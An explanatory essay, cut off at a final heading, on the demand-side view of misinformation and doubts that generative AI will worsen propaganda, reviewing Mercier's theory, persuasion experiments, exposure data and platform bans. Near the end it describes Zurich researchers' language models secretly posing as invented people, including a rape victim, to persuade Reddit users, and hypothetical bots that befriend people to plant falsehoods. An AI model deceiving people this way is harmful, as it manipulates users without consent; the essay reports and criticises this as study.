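# The demand-side view of misinformation and doubts about AI propaganda

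## What is the demand-side view, and why does Hugo Mercier think people are hard to fool?

The demand-side view is a position in the debate over how much harm is done by misinformation, which here means any false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it intends to deceive. People who hold this view think the spread of misinformation depends mainly on how many people want it, because of what they already believe and whom they distrust, and only slightly on how much of it exists. If they are right, artificial intelligence (AI) that makes falsehoods easy to produce should change little. Much of the psychology behind the view comes from Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, who applied it to generative AI in a 2023 paper with Felix Simon and Sacha Altay.

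### Supply, reach and demand

Supply, reach and demand can each limit misinformation. Supply is the amount that people produce and that anyone who looks for it can find. Reach is the number of people who come across a given piece, which depends on platforms, media coverage, money and attention. Demand is people's readiness to seek out, accept or share misinformation, which comes from prior beliefs, group loyalty and distrust of institutions. The binding limit is whichever of the three would change the outcome if relaxed.

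The spread of misinformation can be limited by supply, reach or demand. For example, if nobody has written an article in Estonian claiming that a childhood vaccine makes girls infertile, Estonian parents who would welcome one have nothing to read. Supply is the limit, and a machine that writes the article for free will gain it readers. If hundreds of such articles already exist on websites that nobody visits, reach is the limit. Another hundred would make no difference, but one post by a celebrity might. Finally, the article might appear in the feeds of a million parents, nearly all of whom scroll past because they trust their doctor. Demand is the limit if the few who read and share it were already suspicious of vaccines. More copies or more exposure would then achieve little, and only a change in whom parents trust would matter much.

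The demand-side view assumes that most real cases are like the last one. Supporting that assumption requires a reason to think that people resist what they do not already want to hear, and Mercier set out to provide one.

### Why listeners should not have evolved to be gullible

In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier (2020) argued against a long tradition of treating the public as easily fooled by demagogues and charlatans. His argument begins with evolution. He laid it out in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and credited its basic form to work by Richard Dawkins and a colleague in the 1970s and 1980s. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. Senders who gained nothing would evolve to stop sending, and receivers who lost by listening would evolve to stop listening, much as cave animals can lose their sight. Gullible listeners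 would therefore not stay gullible for long, because others would exploit them until they were better off not listening at all.

Communication depends on some guarantee of honesty, and shared interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Some gazelles leap on the spot in front of the wild dogs that hunt them. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the dogs can safely take it as a sign that a chase would be wasted effort. A foetus and its mother have far more interests in common, but the foetus has no honest way to signal how much nourishment it needs, and the two end up in a hormonal tug-of-war that conveys no information.

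Mercier also argues that humans started out sceptical and became more open, and he rejects the idea of an arms race in which credulous ancestors slowly learned to doubt. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who tries to help them by pointing at something. If the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans was more like a chimpanzee in this respect, humans began deeply sceptical and could safely become more open only because they had ways of checking what others told them. On this view, a tired or distracted person whose checks fail goes back to ignoring everything, rather than believing everything as the arms-race view implies.

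The argument shows at most that listening paid off on average in the conditions under which humans evolved, when people mostly knew who was talking to them. Mercier accepts that the present environment is strange and that people make mistakes in it, but thinks they reject true information more often than they accept false information. People who refuse vaccines, or who think the last US election was fraudulent, have nearly always heard the correct version somewhere and rejected it.

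### How open vigilance works

Mercier uses the term "open vigilance" for the mental checks by which people accept useful messages and reject harmful ones. The most basic check is comparing a message with what the listener already believes. Someone who hears that there is an elephant in the garden has to picture it to understand the sentence, and then notices that it clashes with what they know about elephants and gardens. This check alone makes it hard for an outsider to plant a harmful belief. But it could also keep people from correcting their errors, so they need ways to get past it, and Mercier describes two.

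One thing that can change people's minds is a good argument. Mercier and other psychologists have given people small logical puzzles that nearly everyone gets wrong, with great confidence, and found that they change their answer quite readily once somebody shows them the correct reasoning. Mercier also knows of dozens and perhaps hundreds of experiments in which good arguments moved people in the expected direction, though often not very far. In a well-known political experiment, supporters of the Iraq War became keener on the war after being told that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but Mercier knows of only two documented "backfire" results of this kind.

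Listeners also consider how far to trust the speaker, judging both competence and goodwill. They judge competence by asking, for instance, who saw a mutual friend most recently or who managed to repair the computer last time. Goodwill depends largely on incentives. People distrust even a brother's claims about his hand in poker, because he gains by deceiving them, but they have more reason to believe him in ordinary life, where lying would put a valuable relationship at risk. When people estimate something like the length of the Nile and then learn that an equally well-informed stranger gave a different figure, they move about a third of the way towards it on average, which is somewhat stubborn but hardly irrational.

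People ignore a message that fits badly with their existing beliefs and comes with neither a good argument nor a trusted source. Most advertising and most political campaigning lack both an argument and a trusted source. The viewer knows that the sponsor wants something, cannot judge the sponsor's competence, and has only thirty seconds to hear an argument, so can judge the message only by whether it fits what they already think. Mercier points out that attempts to get round people's defences by exhausting them or influencing them without their awareness have mostly failed. Chinese and Korean captors starved, beat and lectured American prisoners during the Korean War but won, by Mercier's count, about two converts, neither of them sincere. The famous claim that words flashed on a cinema screen sell Coca-Cola was made up.

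### The apparent counterexamples

*Not Born Yesterday* opens with Mercier losing twenty euros to a man who posed as a hospital doctor without his wallet. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes at length Mercier's explanation that the scam relied on politeness. Once the listener has let the claim to be a doctor pass, lending the money follows naturally, and backing out means telling a respectable-looking stranger to his face that he is a fraud. Embarrassment can therefore make a victim hand over the money without being fully convinced.

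Mercier explains rumours and conspiracy theories by distinguishing intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour directly, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold just as confidently but which have little connection to what they do. An employee who has watched the boss shredding documents gets frightened and keeps quiet, but people who claim that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 do so loudly and in public, and do not seem to expect the CIA to come for them. Professing the belief may raise their standing among fellow believers, or prove their loyalty by making them unwelcome everywhere else.

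Wiblin suggested to Mercier that setting such beliefs aside was a bait-and-switch. Mercier partly agreed, saying that people are less vigilant when a belief has no consequences for them, and that such beliefs can still do serious damage if enough people share them. This is a large concession. A vote has almost no consequences for the person casting it, whatever beliefs are behind it, so Mercier's own theory predicts that people are least vigilant about politics.

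Mercier explains quack medicine differently, arguing that the practice comes first and the theory afterwards. About a third of the world's cultures have let blood, because getting something bad out of a sick body strikes people as sensible. Most of them had never heard of Galen, whose authority, along with that of other ancient physicians, is usually blamed for the practice. Learned theories then justified what patients and healers already wanted to do. Mercier says much the same of vaccine refusal. A minority has opposed vaccination in every society since its introduction in Britain, but the stated reasons have varied enormously, from the claim that the smallpox vaccine would turn children into cows to claims that other vaccines would cause sterility or autism. Since the refusal persists while the reasons change, the reasons probably don't cause it. Homoeopathy fits this explanation less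 well. Mercier asked readers of the book to explain its popularity in France and told Wiblin that he had not received a great answer.

Propaganda, or organised communication intended to move opinion towards a sponsor's goal, looks most powerful under dictatorships. Mercier thinks this appearance is mostly due to fear. A German who failed to give the Nazi salute risked death, and a North Korean who grumbles can send a whole family to a prison camp. Wilder statements, such as an official's announcement that the country's leader can teleport, signal loyalty, since only someone with no other allegiance would accept looking so ridiculous. Max Beilby was not entirely persuaded. In Darwinian Business' *Not Born Yesterday, by Hugo Mercier*, Beilby noted that a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, researchers using indirect questioning, which lets people answer without exposing themselves,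 still found widespread support for the invasion among Russians. Fear does not explain that result. Patriotism that predated the propaganda might, or the propaganda itself might, but a poll taken at one moment cannot separate their effects.

### What the experiments found

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) is the broadest test of whether people can spot falsehoods. This meta-analysis pooled the results of 67 papers in which participants rated the accuracy of real-world news items, some true and some that fact-checkers had judged false. The papers covered 194,438 participants in 40 countries, although 88% lived in the United States or Europe.

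Pfänder and Altay calculated two scores. Discernment is the average rating of true news minus the average rating of false news. Scepticism bias is the error on true news minus the error on false news. If a group accepts 50% of the true headlines and 20% of the false ones, its discernment is 30 points. It wrongly rejects 50% of the true headlines and wrongly accepts 20% of the false ones, so its scepticism bias is also 30 points. A group that accepts 80% of the true headlines and 50% of the false ones has the same discernment, but it errs more by believing false headlines than by rejecting true ones.

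| Measure | Pooled effect (standard deviations) | Estimates pointing the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment | 1.12 | 298 of 303 |
| Scepticism bias | 0.32 | 203 of 303 |

People were good at telling true news from false, and they erred somewhat more by doubting true news than by believing false news. In the studies with data on individual participants, about 80% of participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, and 59% leaned towards scepticism.

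The finding on scepticism is the less certain of the two. Nearly all the studies used falsehoods that fact-checkers had picked out, and these may be easier to recognise than ordinary misleading news. For three American papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true news from false, and they erred more towards belief than doubt. Asking people to rate accuracy also makes them think about accuracy, which they may not do while scrolling through a feed.

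Studies of how people rate headlines don't measure whether those headlines change votes. The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between people who receive it and a control group. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) gathered 40 field experiments on American campaigns' letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements, and added nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing. For contact in the last two months before a general election, the earlier experiments gave an average effect of 0.13 points, or roughly one voter in 800, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate was zero, and the nine new studies also averaged zero. Rival campaigns could not have cancelled out an effect, because they would have had no way of knowing which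 voters were in the treatment group.

However, the effect varied with the timing of the contact and the type of election. Contact many months before a general election often shifted opinion when researchers measured it immediately, but the shift had disappeared by election day. In ballot measures, where voters decide on a policy and the ballot gives no party label, the average effect was 3.2 points and clearly above zero. Kalla and Broockman argue that party loyalty and weeks of competing messages leave a late campaign with nothing to add. This pattern fits Mercier's theory, since people are hardest to persuade where their prior beliefs are firmest. But the ballot-measure result does not fit his stronger claim that nearly all mass persuasion fails, because three points would decide many referendums.

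A pollster had complained that experiments with one or two leaflets were like testing the health effects of a single potato chip. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole advertising campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent US$8.9 million over eight months of 2020 on online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It targeted persuadable voters with moderate or low political knowledge and held back a random control group. People in the treatment group received an average of 754 advertisements each. The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout (−0.06 percentage points, standard error 0.12). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

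*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025), an essay on generative AI and elections, cites the trial as evidence of minimal impact on voters. That is right for turnout, but Aggarwal and colleagues had no data on how anyone voted, and they say they cannot tell whether the advertisements lowered people's opinion of Trump or only their enthusiasm. This trial and the experiments that Kalla and Broockman pooled also measured the effects of ordinary campaigning, so their results apply to misinformation only if false claims are no more persuasive than ordinary campaign messages.

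### Credulity towards welcome messages

The reviewer at Traditions of Conflict accepts that people are not gullible in general but disputes that successful deception is therefore rare. The reviewer argues that people who reject messages that clash with their views and plans are credulous towards messages that fit, and that deceivers can exploit this. The con man, for example, took advantage of an ordinary reluctance to insult a respectable stranger, and every society has similar norms and people willing to exploit them. The reviewer suspects that vigilance has even made deceivers more skilled, as with shamans who compete for clients through increasingly elaborate displays of supernatural power.

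Political headlines offer a partial test, because some experiments in the meta-analysis recorded which side each headline favoured. Pfänder and Altay found that participants told true headlines from false ones about equally well whichever side the headlines favoured. Participants were far too sceptical of headlines that favoured the other side, with a bias of 0.58. For headlines that favoured their own side, the bias was −0.20, towards credulity, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.01. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are not gullible about news they like, but that is a generous reading, since the interval only just includes zero.

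Mercier answers that a person who accepts a falsehood because it matches a mistaken belief had already made the mistake, so communication is not really to blame. This works well enough for opinions but less well for actions, since a swindler or an agitator may only need to turn an existing belief into a payment or a riot. The objection still holds for actions, but it threatens Mercier's optimism about human judgement more than it threatens the demand-side view, because readiness to believe welcome messages is a large part of what "demand" means. The demand-side view then also needs the premise that people who want such messages can already get as many as they care to read.

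### The illusory truth effect

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered before, which is called the illusory truth effect. If this effect works on everyone, exposure alone can create belief, and the number of people a claim reaches matters regardless of what they want.

Simon and Altay doubt that the effect of repetition on belief carries over well from the laboratory. They cite a study in which repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. They also cite experiments by Orchinik and colleagues in which the effect vanished when participants distrusted the source or thought the surrounding information was of low quality. Finally, they point to the 754 advertisements per voter in the Acronym trial, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the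 trial measured turnout, not belief.

The reply narrows the effect but doesn't remove it, since repetition still worked on the Republicans, who presumably trusted the speaker. Mercier also names a weakness in open vigilance that could widen the effect again. When several acquaintances tell people the same thing, they often fail to notice that it all came from one source, and so treat each acquaintance as independent evidence. Distrust of the original source protects only listeners who know what that source was, and people who hear a rumour from three friends usually aren't told where it started.

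## Would more, better and more tailored misinformation mislead more people?

In 2023 many journalists and some leading AI researchers predicted that generative AI would soon leave people unable to tell what was true. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) replied in *Misinformation reloaded?* that these fears were overblown. They argued that AI would have modest effects at best, whether by increasing the quantity of misinformation, improving its quality or tailoring it to individual readers. They mostly left aside chatbots' accidental errors because they saw no clear way for the mistakes of well-meaning users to spread and endanger society.

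### Quantity

Extra misinformation spreads further only if people want more than they can find, or if little of it exists. Simon and colleagues think neither is true. Misinformation is already cheap to make and free to read, while good journalism is often behind a paywall, and huge numbers of misleading posts go unnoticed. People have invented false stories throughout history, so few people are likely to be looking for one they can't find. Readers will also accept any story that supports the broad narrative they favour, whatever its details.

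The argument assumes that people consume as much misinformation as they want or as much as is available, whichever is less. Suppose a reader would read up to 20 misleading articles about vaccines a month, and 50,000 are available. That reader will still read only 20 if AI raises the number to 500,000. Another reader would also read up to 20, but speaks a language in which only five such articles exist. That reader reads five, but would read 20 if AI wrote a few hundred more. Simon and colleagues think nearly everyone in rich countries is like the first reader, or wants no such articles at all.

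This formula assumes that supply does not create demand. Suppose the extra articles also put 50 unsought items a month in the first reader's social media feed, and every ten make the reader want one more. Demand then rises from 20 to 25, and consumption also rises, even though supply was never scarce. Simon and colleagues say that AI is unlikely to increase demand but give no separate argument for this. Mercier's theory of open vigilance provides one, since people who reject unwelcome messages should not come to want more of them. The illusory truth effect suggests that exposure could increase demand, at least among people who trust the source.

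Thousands of unread posts show that supply is not the limit, but people may have left them unread because they never saw them rather than because they did not want them. A better sign of demand is that conspiracy theories are more popular in more corrupt countries, even though they are easy to find online everywhere. That is only a correlation, and corrupt countries may also have more real conspiracies and worse newspapers.

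### How much misinformation people see

The case also rests on measurements of exposure. *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) cites a 2020 estimate by Jennifer Allen and colleagues that misinformation made up 0.15% of Americans' overall media diet. Its share of online news alone is higher, because the overall diet includes television, where most people get much of their news. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), a review in *Nature*, gathers results from many such studies. The Twitter figures below come from a 2019 study of the 2016 election by Nir Grinberg and colleagues.

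| What researchers measured | Share of the total | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election | 5.9% to untrustworthy sites | The fifth of people with the most conservative diets made 62% of these visits |
| Political links seen on Twitter in the 2016 US campaign | 6.7% from untrustworthy sources | 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures |
| Web traffic in the US, UK, France and Germany, 2017–2021 | 0.1–4.4% to untrustworthy sites | – |
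| Vaccine-sceptical content online in the US, 2016–2019 | – | Under 1% of people consumed 85% of it |
| Extremist channels on YouTube, July–December 2020 | – | 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure |

Americans, however, guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Budak and colleagues blame statistics reported without a denominator for this impression. Newspapers often repeated that posts by Russian trolls had reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but rarely mentioned that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

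Most of these studies classify whole websites rather than individual articles, so they count true stories on bad sites as misinformation and miss false or misleading stories on good ones. They also leave out group chats, memes and people's own posts. Most of the data are from 2021 or earlier, before AI text became cheap to produce, so they describe a baseline rather than AI's effects on it.

Low exposure does not by itself show low demand, but Budak and colleagues have more direct evidence of demand. When the far-right social network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because Parler's users moved to similar sites. On YouTube, only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and many viewers of those channels subscribed to them or followed links from elsewhere.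 In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, users who saw posts in date order got more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the ordinary algorithmic feed.

The last result also suggests that platforms were holding misinformation back. Acerbi and colleagues say misinformation is rare partly because people work to suppress it, and Simon and colleagues likewise credit journalists, fact-checkers and other experts. This concession is awkward for the demand-side view. If people see little misinformation partly because platforms restrict it, then limited reach also keeps exposure down, and exposure could rise without any change in what people want.

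### Quality and the break-even calculation

AI might also make misinformation more convincing, for instance by giving it a scientific tone and plausible references. Simon and colleagues reply that producers could already do this. Photoshop has long made fake images look real, and producers who don't use such tools may prefer material that looks homemade and authentic. Fact-checkers struggle more with real pictures taken out of context and with crude edits than with deepfakes. Even if misinformation became more convincing, most people would never see it, because they get their news from a few mainstream outlets.

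Reliable outlets can use AI too. Simon and colleagues claim that, because misinformation is so rare, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. They cite Acerbi and colleagues, whose main text gives no such range, although their model implies one. The model scores an information environment by the share of all news items that are reliable and accepted, minus the share that are misinformation and accepted. If misinformation is a fraction *m* of what people see, the gains cancel out when

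*m* × (gain for misinformation) = (1 − *m*) × (gain for reliable news),

so the break-even ratio is (1 − *m*)/*m*. Take 100 news items, five of them misinformation. If people become one percentage point more likely to accept reliable items, they accept 0.95 more of them on average. To add 0.95 accepted falsehoods, acceptance of misinformation would have to rise by 19 points, because 95/5 = 19. If only one item in 100 is misinformation, the ratio is 99/1 = 99. It would then be impossible to cancel even a one-point gain for reliable news, since people in experiments already accept about 30% of false news and the figure cannot rise by 99 points.

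Acerbi and colleagues built the model for a different purpose, to compare ways of improving the information people have. They assumed that people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. In their simulations, cutting the 30% to zero did about as much good as raising the 60% to 61%. Using the formula alone, the cut does slightly better, adding 1.5 points compared with 0.95 for the rise, but both gains are tiny beside a starting score of 55.5.

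The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation assumes that AI will make reliable news more appealing, which nobody had shown in 2023. If AI helped only misinformation, the score would fall, though not by much. Even if people came to believe every false item they saw, it would drop only from 55.5 to 52.

The model by Acerbi and colleagues also treats all items as equally important. If the average false item did ten times as much harm as the average reliable item did good, the break-even ratio at a 5% share would drop from 19 to 1.9. Acerbi and colleagues admit that their model ignores extraordinarily damaging falsehoods. They answer that a reliable item could counter each false one, so that accepting the correction does as much good as accepting the falsehood does harm. But that works only when the correction reaches the person who accepted the falsehood. Most reliable news is about something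 else, such as football results, and wouldn't help a parent who has read that a vaccine causes sterility.

Averages also hide the people who consume a lot of misinformation. For someone whose news is half misinformation, the break-even ratio is one, so equal improvements to misinformation and reliable news would cancel out. Budak and colleagues agree that average exposure is low, but they want platforms to measure exposure among fringe groups, where they think the risk of violence and other real-world harm is greatest.

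Acerbi and colleagues tested whether accepting misinformation could lead to more of it. In one version of their model, each accepted falsehood made further falsehoods more common, as sharing and recommendation algorithms might, and each accepted reliable item did the same for reliable news. Misinformation took over only when its feedback was about 100 times as strong as that of reliable news. This addresses part of the worry that supply creates demand, but the researchers assumed the strength of the feedback rather than measuring it.

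### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes may also help people dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Simon and colleagues accept limited evidence that this works for politicians, but they deny that it depends on AI. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape years before generative AI was widely available. They argue that whether people accept such a denial depends more on partisanship and how much they already trust the person making it than on what the technology can do.

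That may be true of a politician's supporters, but it does not deal with a general loss of trust in recordings and photographs. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes Emilio Ferrara's argument that once fakes are everywhere and look just like authentic material, people will rationally discount all digital evidence because checking it takes too much effort. This is a prediction, not a finding, but it concerns the kind of error that Pfänder and Altay found to be more common, doubting true news.

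Acerbi and colleagues' model suggests that such doubts could matter more than belief in fakes. If acceptance of reliable news fell from 60% to 58%, the model's score would drop by 1.9 points, more than the 1.5 points it currently loses to all accepted misinformation. This could happen without any demand for misinformation. Simon and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims about AI may themselves reduce trust in accurate news.

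### Personalisation

The third claim was that AI would write a different message for each reader, playing on that person's beliefs and preferences. This would extend microtargeting, which uses data about a narrow group or a single person to choose or write a message for them. Simon and colleagues thought the idea plausible at first sight but raised several objections.

A tailored message still has to reach the person it was written for. Advertisers and campaigns reach people through targeting systems that generative AI does not directly improve, so the cost of delivery stays the same. Political persuasion is also hard whether or not the message is targeted. Targeted political messages had shown limited effects, partly because many people pay no attention to them, and studies of advertisements matched to personality had found small effects at best, which varied with the context. Language models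 had no direct information about their users and could not represent the full range of people's values, so it was unproven that they could personalise messages well enough to make them more persuasive.

Some of these objections will last longer than others. What a model knows about its user depends on the product and can change quickly, whereas the claim that persuasion is difficult is about people. Simon and colleagues also relied on the distinction between writing a message and delivering it, which no longer holds if the reader is already talking to the machine. They mentioned in a footnote that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside as entirely speculative.

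### Getting misinformation in front of people

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with a different argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, they argued that getting misinformation into people's feeds is far harder than making it, and that generative AI does nothing to make this easier. In their example, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market that year. The image was poor (its fence bars blurred together), and a hoaxer could have used Photoshop or an old photograph instead. They think it worked because the account that posted it had a blue tick, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it.

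Simon and colleagues cite this argument with approval, but it is about reach, while theirs is mainly about demand. The investors who sold shares were presumably not hoping to read that the Pentagon was on fire, but they reacted because the news seemed to come from a credible source. If reach is the limit, AI will change little only as long as it does not make large audiences easier to reach. Loth and colleagues report the view that it will make this easier, because AI agents can plan and coordinate whole campaigns, so that computing power replaces human labour as the constraint. They offer little measurement of how many people such campaigns reach.

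The best evidence for the importance of reach comes from a 2024 study in *Science*, in which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to estimate how much Facebook content had discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method. The researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that Facebook users had viewed widely in the first three months of the vaccine rollout, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

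The links had 2.7 billion views in total, 0.3% of them for stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. Flagged stories reduced vaccination intentions more per view, but sceptical stories that nobody had flagged, many of them from mainstream outlets, reduced intentions 46 times as much overall because far more people saw them. The most-viewed headline, from a respected news organisation, suggested that the vaccine had killed a doctor, although the article said that the cause of death was uncertain. The headline had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together.

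Allen estimated that the unflagged content may have lowered vaccination intentions by 2.3 percentage points, or about 3 million people, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). She called the 3 million figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It assumes that what people say in a survey after reading a headline carries over to what they do months later, and experiments on political persuasion give reason to doubt that.

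Both sides can cite this study. It confirms that outright fake news has a tiny audience. But a headline that leads readers to a false conclusion counts as misinformation on any broad definition. Its readers did not have to seek it out or distrust doctors, because a source they trusted showed it to them. The spread of such headlines is limited by reach, and cheaper text does not remove that limit, because the headline already cost almost nothing to write. AI cannot easily copy the newspaper's audience and reputation.

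Researchers also disagreed about the definition of misinformation in a wider dispute. In a 2024 commentary in *Nature*, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues called online misinformation an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think, and Scientific American contrasted their position with the sceptics' view. In *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2024), Ecker and colleagues argue more fully that misinformation is not negligible under reasonably inclusive definitions, and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviour. The vaccine study supports both points, although it estimates the effect on behaviour only indirectly. Their argument is weaker against the narrower claim about AI, because misinformation can be harmful without more of it causing more harm.

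### What happened when platforms removed accounts and posts

Removing misinformation is a rough test of the same question in reverse. If demand alone determined how much misinformation people consumed, they would replace whatever a platform took away. Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts after the Capitol attack. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, Stefan McCabe and colleagues (2024) studied a panel of 599,686 American users, including 1,361 whom Twitter had removed. They found that the bans reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter.

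The people who remained on Twitter did not make up the difference, even though they were free to post and share the same claims. This suggests a small number of accounts had been supplying an audience that would not go to much trouble to find substitutes. But the dispute over the 2020 election was also ending, so some of the fall might have happened anyway, and a fall on Twitter does not show what people read elsewhere. The committed readers who left Parler went to other sites.

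*The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) compared posts from before and after Facebook tightened its rules on false claims about vaccines. Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content, along with some pro-vaccine content, but overall engagement with anti-vaccine content did not fall. Broniatowski explained this partly by demand. "There's a broader ecosystem and there's demand for this content," he said in the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *How Covid misinformation stayed one step ahead of Facebook*.

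The study also supports a rival explanation based on reach. CIDRAP's *Facebook's policy on anti-COVID vaccine content didn't stop users from finding it* reported that Facebook's design let groups promote one another's content and repost what the company had deleted. Removing posts without breaking those connections reduces supply but does little to reduce reach. Engagement is also a poor guide to what most people see, because likes and comments come disproportionately from a small group of active users. So the result is strong evidence that supply is not the limit, but it cannot show whether the limit is demand or reach.

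The Twitter and Facebook results are compatible if misinformation has two kinds of audience. Enthusiasts look for it and find it again when a platform removes it, so how much they see is limited by how much they want. Other people see it only when someone they follow shares it, so their exposure is limited by its reach. More supply would have little effect on either group unless it also brought new ways of reaching people.

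### Poorer and less free countries

Simon and colleagues relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and said that AI might do more harm elsewhere. This is plausible because misleading content may reach more people where reliable news outlets are scarce or controlled by governments. Platforms also do less to stop it there. Budak and colleagues note that Facebook devoted 3.2 million hours in 2020 to finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but spent only 13% of that time on material from outside the United States. A year later it offered its services in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70.

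Supply could be scarce in some of these languages, as it was for the reader who could find only five articles. If so, free AI text would have more effect there than in English. Few studies have measured exposure in such places, and *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024) reports that this has become harder because platforms have been ending data-sharing arrangements with researchers, particularly in the Global South.

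## Why did Scott Alexander doubt a chatbot propaganda apocalypse?

Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as speculation the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then mislead them. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist, had seriously considered that idea earlier in 2023, in a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought it would happen to a very limited degree or not at all, and gave probabilities for five predictions about 2030. The post is an informal essay with almost no data, but it covers cases the academic paper leaves out.

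### The argument from Alex Berenson

Alexander started with the simpler worry that chatbots will write misinformation in bulk. Alex Berenson, an American writer, already produces arguments against COVID-19 vaccines, and Alexander expected chatbots to be much worse at it for many years. Yet most people have read none of Berenson's work, or have come across one or two pieces by chance. How many such arguments a person sees depends on what the media choose to cover and on that person's own viewing habits. A million chatbots imitating Berenson would change neither, because he already writes more than most people will ever read. Versions tailored to parents or to liberals might add something, but Alexander expected the returns to diminish quickly, since several anti-vaccine writers already cater to different audiences.

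This argument is about reach more than demand. Viewing habits partly reflect what people want, but coverage decisions don't, and Alexander never says that people would reject Berenson's articles if they saw them. The argument would therefore fail if something put the articles in front of more people, even if people still wanted the same things.

### Bots that argue and bots that befriend

Alexander takes two such possibilities from the blogger Philosophy Bear, though he warns that his reconstruction may not match the original. In the milder scenario, chatbots pose as friendly strangers in people's Twitter replies and private messages. They answer questions about vaccines, respond to objections and focus on whatever the person is least sure of. In the worse scenario, half of a person's online friends, including some they have known for years, are secretly bots run by a company or movement.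 Most of what the bots post is good, but occasionally one mentions a grandmother who died instantly after getting the vaccine.

The Berenson argument does not apply to either kind of bot, because both bring the message to the reader. A bot that has posed as a friend for two years also gets past much of what Mercier calls open vigilance, because the reader has come to trust it, and most propaganda lacks a trusted source.

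Philosophy Bear's own concern was class. The chips that run these models are expensive, so the wealthy would control the most bots, and charging fees to keep bots out would also make the internet less democratic. Philosophy Bear advised people to log off and organise in person. Belshaw's *Logging off from AI?* quotes an essay that similarly predicts that fake dating profiles and fake crowds in comment sections will drive people offline.

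### Social filters and the Reddit experiment

Alexander, a well-known blogger, says he already lives in the chatbot apocalypse, because crowds of people with poor arguing skills try to befriend him to win his support. He ignores nearly all of them and talks to people he knows, people his community vouches for and people who have said something original. Less famous users gather in small communities whose jargon and standards off-the-shelf chatbots probably can't copy. He admits that some people argue with random strangers in their replies, and that bots might cause trouble there.

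Knowing someone in person is a good filter no matter how clever bots become. The other filters work only against mediocre bots, because a better bot could say original things and win over the members who vouch for newcomers.

Researchers at the University of Zurich came close to testing the milder scenario on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 9to5Mac's *Reddit users ‘psychologically manipulated’ by unauthorized AI experiment* reported that for several months they secretly ran accounts on which language models posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. According to the draft results, reported by iAfrica, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often a reply led someone to mark their view as changed. Users never raised concerns that AI might have written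 the comments.

This is evidence against Alexander's confidence in communities, because the forum has regular members and extensive rules. It is weaker evidence that bots can convert the public. These users had asked to hear the other side, marking a view as changed takes almost no effort, and the change may not last. The human comments presumably included many hasty ones, and the invented life stories may explain some of the persuasion.

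The figures also come from a study that the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, although the researchers told the models that users had given informed consent. The moderators found out only afterwards. The university's ethics committee had warned that the experiment would be exceptionally challenging, but its recommendations were not binding. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers did not follow them and that the principal investigator received a formal warning. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the experiment plainly unethical. A proper replication would need people's consent, so they would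 know that they may be talking to a machine.

### Proof of humanity and payment

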